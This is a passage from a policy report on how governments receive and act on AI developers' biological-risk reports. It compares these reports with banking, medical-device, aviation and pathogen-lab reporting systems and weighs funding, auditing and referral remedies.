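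A report that nobody reads when it arrives may matter years later, when a detective searches for a name. This is good evidence for defenders of unread filings, but the benefit depends on having millions of reports and searchers who know what they're looking for. GAO estimated that relatively few local police agencies requested searches, and some may not have known that the reports existed. The reports also seem to turn up less often in terrorism cases, which are closer to biological attacks than most financial crime. In 2025, 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations had links to bank filings, compared with 47.6% in its organized-crime drug program.

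Banks rarely learn whether a particular report helped. FinCEN published 12 alerts, advisories, notices and trend studies in the 2025 fiscal year, and it meets with companies to discuss threats. But law enforcement agencies don't usually track how useful the banks' reports were, so FinCEN can't tell the banks, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022).

A small FinCEN program works much faster. When criminals steal money online, FinCEN alerts its counterparts abroad, who already know to try to freeze it. The program took 392 referrals in 2025, and its partners froze about half of the $362.6 million that victims reported.

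At the other extreme, banks must file a form whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious. Law enforcement used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million forms filed from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). GAO advised FinCEN to cut the number of unused forms, for example by raising the threshold.

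Medical device reporting shows that an agency may not act consistently on the reports it receives. Manufacturers and hospitals sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than 4.4 million reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions between September 2019 and December 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. In 1997, GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* had already found that the FDA didn't act systematically to get reported problems resolved, so the system failed to give early warning.

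Twelve years later, the health department's inspector general found that the FDA's device center still didn't consistently read new reports promptly and rarely acted when companies filed late (Becker's Spine Review's *HHS Report Criticizes Oversight of Device Safety by FDA Device Center*). According to HealthLeaders, analysts recorded so little about their reviews that it was hard to trace the response to any one event. From 2019 to 2022, 13.6% of reports were still late, and more than two-thirds of those arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the problem. The FDA's earlier leniency may have contributed to these delays, but the findings are too far apart in time to prove it.

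The archive had gaps. At least 526 hospitals and nursing homes should have submitted an annual report for 2006, but the center could produce only 220, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. Either the others never filed or the center lost their reports. An inquiry relying on the archive would have missed more than half of the expected reports.

The FDA's history also gives little support to the idea that staffing grows to match filings. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) examined a later stage, after a device proves faulty, and found too few staff. According to FDA Law Blog's *Recalls* (2025), officials concentrated on the most dangerous cases and often skipped the status reports that manufacturers file during a recall. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had started to hire more recall staff, but a hiring freeze in early 2025 left the posts empty.

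Sometimes warnings reach the company before they reach the regulator. Between 2010 and 2021, Philips Respironics received thousands of reports of problems with its breathing machines, whose parts were breaking down and releasing toxic material into people's lungs, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank. CEPR blames a system in which manufacturers control the reporting. ProPublica reported that the FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021, although such reports don't prove that a machine caused a death. An AI developer would likewise be the first to have evidence of a biological danger, and would decide how to describe it.

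### Reports that experts read

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have sent confidential reports of close calls and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. More than 10,000 now arrive each month, and a safety analyst screens every one, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter and add the report to a database that others can search. If a hazard seems to need fixing, they alert an organization with the authority to fix it.

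NASA has sent more than 8,150 of these alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Nearly all reports lead to no alert, but an expert still reads them and other pilots can learn from them. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and *ASRS Database Online* describes the system's mission as getting information to the authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. An office with few powers can evidently be useful if it knows which authorities can act, which is encouraging for CAISI. But the figures are NASA's own, and they count alerts sent, not hazards fixed or accidents prevented.

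NASA describes its reporting system for pilots as voluntary and non-punitive, so pilots could stop reporting if they thought nobody paid attention to their reports. Many still report, which suggests they find it worthwhile, though protection from punishment is another reason to do so. Companies' tips about suspicious AI users are also voluntary, and a company that never hears back might stop sending them.

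The Federal Select Agent Program is closer to the subject. The CDC and the Agriculture Department run it to regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and ricin. In 2024 the program oversaw 230 registered organizations and carried out 196 inspections. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a category that includes needlesticks and spills.

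Federal Select Agent Program staff reviewed each release to see whether it could have exposed a worker. They found that 231 had, and in nearly all of those cases the laboratory arranged medical checks or treatment, for 945 people in total. Nobody became ill, according to the program. It referred all nine losses to the FBI. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors.

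Laboratories also hear back from the Federal Select Agent Program, which took an average of 19 business days to send out a final inspection report in 2025.

Even these specialists missed incidents. The program counted 10 between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to make a pathogen completely harmless before treating it as safe. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found 11 more. The reporting form had no question about such failures, so the program couldn't easily count them or work out why they happened. The program had referred similar incidents elsewhere for investigation, but it didn't refer two that happened in 2014 at the health department, which the CDC is part of. A later audit, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), found weaknesses in the program's independence and gaps in staffing and training.

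In response, the program added the missing category to its form in November 2017, wrote criteria for referring violations and created new training for inspectors. GAO lists every recommendation from both audits as implemented. The state AI incident forms could leave a similar gap because they have no specific question about biology or uplift.

### Why some systems learn

| System | Reports a year | Who reads them | What filers hear back | What audits found |
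|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank suspicious-activity reports | 4.8 million | Investigators searching for a name or a pattern | General alerts and trends, but rarely whether a report helped | Wide use, but little tracking of which reports were useful |
| Medical-device reports | About 1.3 million | FDA analysts, often late as of 2009 | Little that auditors could trace as of 2009 | No reliable early warning in 1997, and too few recall staff in 2025 |
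| Aviation safety reports | More than 120,000 | An aviation expert screens each one | Published lessons and safety alerts | The figures are NASA's own |
| Pathogen losses and releases | 282 | Specialists review each release, and the FBI receives losses | Direct contact, inspection findings and a public annual report | 11 incidents missed because of a poor form, since corrected |

Volume matters, but it doesn't fully explain the differences, because NASA's analysts screen more than 400 times as many reports as the pathogen program receives. Legal power doesn't explain them either. NASA can't order an airline to do anything, while the FDA regulates the companies that report to it.

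At NASA and the pathogen program, someone who knows the field reads each report and can pass it to somebody with an obvious job to do. For example, a doctor can treat an exposed technician, and an airport can repaint a confusing runway marking. FinCEN's program for stolen money works for the same reason. Reports are much less useful when they stop with the first reader. In 2016 GAO found that senior officials at four of the eight federal departments it reviewed didn't routinely receive incident reports from high-containment laboratories.

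People other than the filer also learn from these two systems. A pilot can read about another pilot's mistake, and laboratories learn from common problems at other laboratories. AI developers could learn something from California's annual report on AI incidents, but anonymized totals would show them very little about how another company's safeguards failed.

Outside scrutiny helped the pathogen program, which corrected its form after GAO searched for incidents the program had missed. It wasn't enough at the FDA, where auditors have found weak follow-up since the 1990s. An audit seems to help most when the agency has enough staff to carry out the auditors' recommendations.

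By these standards, SB 53 only sets up the collection of internal-use summaries, because officials have no stated duty to read, share or answer them. The EU AI Office gave better feedback in October, when its requests for more information showed OpenAI and Anthropic that somebody was reading their reports.

Even a good reporting system may need to be paired with an active search for problems. In BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), researchers call the FDA's device database a useful adjunct to active surveillance, in which officials search routine health data for problems instead of waiting for reports. For AI, the nearest equivalent is testing the models, as CAISI does.

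### A few filings instead of millions

Unlike most of these, AI biological risk reports are very few in number. If six large developers each filed a summary every three months, Cal OES would receive 24 a year, and only some would discuss biology in any detail. Two people could read them all. If the office didn't read a report or act on it, the likely reason would be that it had nobody who could understand the report or no way to respond, rather than too many reports.

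The FDA's record is therefore a weak guide to how the agencies that receive AI reports will fail. More analysts would probably have helped the FDA's device center, but two more emergency planners wouldn't help Cal OES evaluate an uplift trial.

The encouraging evidence from banking is also less applicable here because there are so few reports. Investigators can find a suspect by searching millions of bank reports, but 24 summaries of internal-use risk give them little to search. Tips that name suspicious users would be better suited to such searches, but recipients can't count on getting them.

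Banks' reports can also go unread without intolerable harm, because a money launderer usually leaves other traces. About 88% of the Internal Revenue Service's new criminal investigations began with something other than a bank's report. But a single AI report about a dangerous pathogen could matter more than all the others together. If nobody acted on it and people were harmed, its usefulness to a later inquiry would do little to make up for that harm.

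The pathogen program is the best comparison. It deals with biology, receives only about five reports of losses and releases a week, and shows that specialists can review such reports one by one. But most of its cases are familiar accidents with a standard response, and it can suspend a laboratory's registration if something is badly wrong. There is no standard response to a report that a model gives novices a fivefold uplift, and AI developers don't hold a license that Cal OES could suspend.

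Having so few filings also makes it hard for officials to learn how to evaluate them. Staff at the pathogen program see enough needlesticks and spills to know what an ordinary one looks like, but an official who gets one hard biological filing a year will still have little experience when the next one arrives.

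## What would make recipients able to judge and respond?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing to a working model. Like CAISI, it has no direct power to regulate companies, but it has more money, more staff and better access to government leaders. A recipient of AI biological risk reports needs all three, along with biologists and a dependable way to reach health and security agencies. None of the main American proposals would provide all of these.

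### What Britain has that CAISI lacks

In July 2026 AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. CAISI has about $15 million this year, so AISI's budget must be a little under $90 million. AISI therefore probably has one and a half to two times as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing, contractors or long trials. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute.

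AISI has tested models for biological risk since at least 2024, when it evaluated two leading models with CAISI's predecessor. AISI and CAISI still have an agreement to share research and testing. Companies appear to take AISI's testers seriously, since OpenAI and Anthropic credited them with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. But the main worry about those models was hacking, and someone who can get past a safeguard may not know whether the answer it was blocking would work in a laboratory.

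AISI's leaders are also well connected. In July its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had become its interim director the previous September. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. If its testers found something alarming, they would know whom to call, and that person would probably listen. But the partners that Transformer names deal with technology and security, not disease, so Britain may also find it hard to get a biological finding to a health agency. If a company ignored AISI, a different part of government would have to force the company to act.

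### Four ways to get a report to an expert

A government could hire specialists for each recipient. A virologist, a toxicologist, a statistician and a security analyst with a clearance could handle most biological reports. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, the four would cost $1.4 million a year, more than double what California's governor requested for all of Cal OES's work on AI reports. The specialists would already have permission to see the filings and could start reading within an hour.

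The specialists might not have much to read. If Cal OES received 24 risk summaries a year, its toxicologist could go months without seeing a relevant one. Hiring four specialists for each of the five recipients would also take 20 people from a small pool that AI companies, testing organizations and national laboratories already recruit from. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and says senior researchers would need more. Hiring people away from developers' safety teams might make the reports worse. Part-time contracts would ease the shortage, and the EU AI Office has tried something similar with its hired consortium.

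A second remedy is to send every filing to one expert federal office. It would receive enough reports to keep a few specialists in practice, and it could notice when two companies measured uplift differently. IFP estimates that a basic version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The larger sum includes $24.6 million to build tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and track the field.

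The Commerce Department could start expanding CAISI without Congress. IFP notes that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, about 70% of it flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $26 million would take less than 2% of the flexible part. Other agencies could also lend staff to CAISI. This may be the fastest way for it to get a toxicologist, but IFP considers such loans too piecemeal to support even the smaller version of the center.

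A single office is easier for politicians to control. The Trump administration has already removed one CAISI director and stopped the center from publishing its assessments. If only CAISI received the reports, officials could suppress a finding that embarrassed the administration or a company it favored, and no state would have a copy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes a related complaint about the unpublished White House testing framework, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews of frontier models. Sending copies to the states and publishing the office's conclusions, without the dangerous details, would make it harder to hide a finding.

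Governments could instead require developers to hire outside auditors, and then read the audits themselves. The developers would bear most of the cost. An auditor inside the company could also see transcripts and question the people who ran a trial, which an official reading a summary can't do. But the company would be the auditor's client, and an auditor who finds serious faults may not be hired again. The agency would still need someone able to tell a careful audit from a superficial one. And an audit done once or twice a year can't help with a tip about someone preparing an attack now.

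The cheapest remedy is to require recipients to refer biological reports to a named agency within a fixed time. A law could direct uplift results to a national laboratory, reports of suspicious users to the FBI, and possible cases of illness to the CDC and the state health department. It might allow one day for reports that meet urgency triggers agreed in advance and two weeks for the rest. The filing form would need a question about biology so that officials with no scientific training would know which reports to refer. The federal program for dangerous pathogens already refers every reported loss to the FBI.

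A deadline for sending a report does little good unless the agency that receives it has a deadline for answering. California can order Cal OES to refer a report, but it can't order the FBI or a national laboratory to reply. Requiring a reply would take a federal law or a set of agreements. The laboratory would also need people to read the reports, and two scientists would cost about $700,000 a year at IFP's rate.

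| Remedy | Rough yearly cost | Use with a disputed uplift trial | Use with an urgent tip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in each recipient | $1.4 million per office | High, if the office has the right field | High | Too few experts to hire, and too few reports to keep them in practice |
| One expert federal office | $26 million to $84 million | Highest, because it can test the model | High, if cleared staff are on call | Political control |
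| Outside auditors | Developers pay most of it | Moderate, if the auditor knows biology | Almost none | Auditors depend on their clients |
| Referral within a fixed time | About $700,000 for two scientists | Moderate, if the agency has to answer | Highest | States can't compel federal agencies to reply |

A referral rule is the best place to start, because it costs little and would help with urgent reports. The rule wouldn't settle a dispute over an uplift trial if the laboratory had no access to the model, so it would work better alongside a stronger CAISI. Putting specialists in every state office seems like the worst use of the money, although each office needs at least one person who can recognize an important report.

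### What Congress has considered

The most modest federal bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in the last week of June. It would raise CAISI's funding by $5 million, to $20 million, and write the agency into law, which would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. At IFP's rate, the increase would pay for about 14 people, who would be shared among hacking, biology and everything else. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

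The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and make it either part of another Commerce Department office or a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with testing for danger. The Energy Department has the most to offer for biological reports because of its national laboratories.

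In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious discussion draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could recover its costs through fees on large developers and auditors. If six large developers split the full amount, each would pay about $17 million a year. The draft would also let the Commerce Department pay scientists as much as the vice president earns and remove a limit of 15 on a similar kind of appointment at NIST.

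Several parts of the draft would fix problems with the state laws. CAISI's director would have to review every report developers filed, including confidential reports on internal use, which California officials may leave unread. The draft would also count any failure of a model's safeguards as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. This definition would probably cover the five cases in which scientists got around safeguards on Anthropic's models. Read literally, it might also cover every successful jailbreak, so CAISI could receive far more reports than it could examine.

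The hypothetical trial that found a fivefold uplift still wouldn't count as an incident under the draft. Its participants used a model with the filters off, so no safeguard failed. The developer would have to publish the result when it released the model, but it could remove details to protect public safety.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft does less to get reports to the right agency. It would let the director refer matters that arise from audits to federal agencies with "relevant regulatory jurisdiction," but it sets no deadline. The CDC and the FBI don't regulate AI companies, so the phrase fits them poorly. The director would have to consult the White House science office, the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies about testing methods. The health department isn't on the list, though the director could add it. But the draft would guarantee the director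 a place in White House discussions of AI policy and allow assessments to go straight to the National Security Council, which might have helped CAISI during the dispute over Mythos and Fable.

These provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A toxicologist with a permanent post might hesitate to leave it for an office guaranteed for only three years. The commerce secretary would appoint the director for no fixed term, so the office would remain open to political pressure.

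The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would leave in place state laws on what happens after a model's release, so its effect on SB 53 would depend on which of that law's duties courts assigned to development and which to the period after release. The federal rules would exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less, which must report incidents under the state laws. State attorneys general could ask for copies of the federal reports, so officials outside Washington could still read them, but those officials would be lawyers rather than biologists or emergency managers.

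According to Transformer, by July the override had nearly ended the draft's chances in this Congress. Its supporters have tried to pass parts of it separately. One part became the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January will have to start again.

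### Would the new auditors know biology?

Companies will start hiring auditors without waiting for Congress. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

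| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

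Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments mentions biology or requires a company to show the audit to CAISI or any other recipient. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a computer security firm to check access to the model's weights. The accord may still be useful if the White House's task force later asks to see the audits, because by then the auditors will have had time to learn how the companies work.

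Illinois will require independent audits of large developers every year from 2028, and unlike the accord, this requirement is legally binding. Officials there could learn from an audit whether a company ran the tests it described, which none of the three states can easily check now. But an auditor could confirm that a company ran an uplift trial and still miss that it was too small to support its conclusion. Officials would need an auditor who judged the quality of the evidence as well as the company's compliance.

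Auditors will probably have biological expertise only where it is required, as the EU's Code of Practice does for outside evaluators. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would instead require auditors to get a license from CAISI, whose director would have to find their methods adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on who should get a license.

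The same draft would require auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude SecureBio and other experts who also work for developers. A strict reading might leave hardly any auditors who are both independent and knowledgeable about biological testing. An auditing firm could hire university biologists who have never worked for an AI company, though they would need time to learn how to test a model.

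It is also difficult for auditors to stay independent when the company they audit pays them. The draft would give auditors access to unredacted records and make them disclose any limits the company imposed. If an auditor learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the company would then have seven days to respond. These protections are strong, but the draft would also shield auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct, so a careless auditor might lose its license but wouldn't have to pay damages. As Transformer points out, companies also wouldn't have to follow an auditor's recommendations.

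Lawmakers could reduce this dependence by having CAISI choose each company's auditor and pay it from the fees that developers owe. CAISI would then need to know which auditors were competent in biology, so the government would still need some experts of its own.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Some of the money for reading reports might protect more people if governments spent it on general defenses against disease. Vaccines, treatments and early detection of outbreaks help no matter which AI model an attacker used, and they also help when there was no attacker.

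Much of the outside advice to the government also covers much more than reports. In December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made five recommendations to a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025). Two asked Congress to give CAISI the resources to track what general-purpose AI can do in biology and the authority to define which specialized biological models are dangerous. The other three concerned access to sensitive biological data, safety rules for laboratories that use AI to design biological agents, and a law on gene synthesis.

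The reporting laws miss many specialized models, and developers often release these models without basic safety checks. Pannu's proposal would fill this gap, which agencies can't do just by getting better at reading reports. CAISI would keep a list of worrying capabilities, review it at least every six months, and develop tests that developers could use before building or releasing a model. The test results would lead to set precautions, such as keeping the most dangerous models' code and weights private. A narrow list would spare most researchers extra work.

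Harvard's Belfer Center gives even more attention to general defenses. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) organize their August recommendations around prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. The biological risks of general-purpose AI are one of four subjects under prevention, alongside biological data, specialized AI tools, and DNA screening and laboratory regulation. Most of the other recommendations concern detecting an outbreak, identifying who caused it and limiting the damage.

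RAND takes a similar view in a report from the same month. Its nine measures include restricting access to dangerous information and materials, detecting misuse, and preparing the public health system. RAND treats this preparation as a deterrent because an attacker has less to gain if a country can contain an outbreak. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches."

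The objection is persuasive against spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reading reports, but much less so against the sums proposed. Employing two scientists for a year to answer referrals would cost less than half of what Active Site spent on its single trial. The full budget IFP proposes for CAISI is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and most of it would fund model testing rather than reading reports.

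Reports can also improve general defenses. If a health agency knew which kinds of biological agent a suspicious user had asked about, it could decide which treatments to check first, and a DNA supplier could watch for particular orders. Defenses against contagious disease would do little against a toxin, which doesn't spread from person to person. Toxins or venoms were the main subject of two of Anthropic's five cases.
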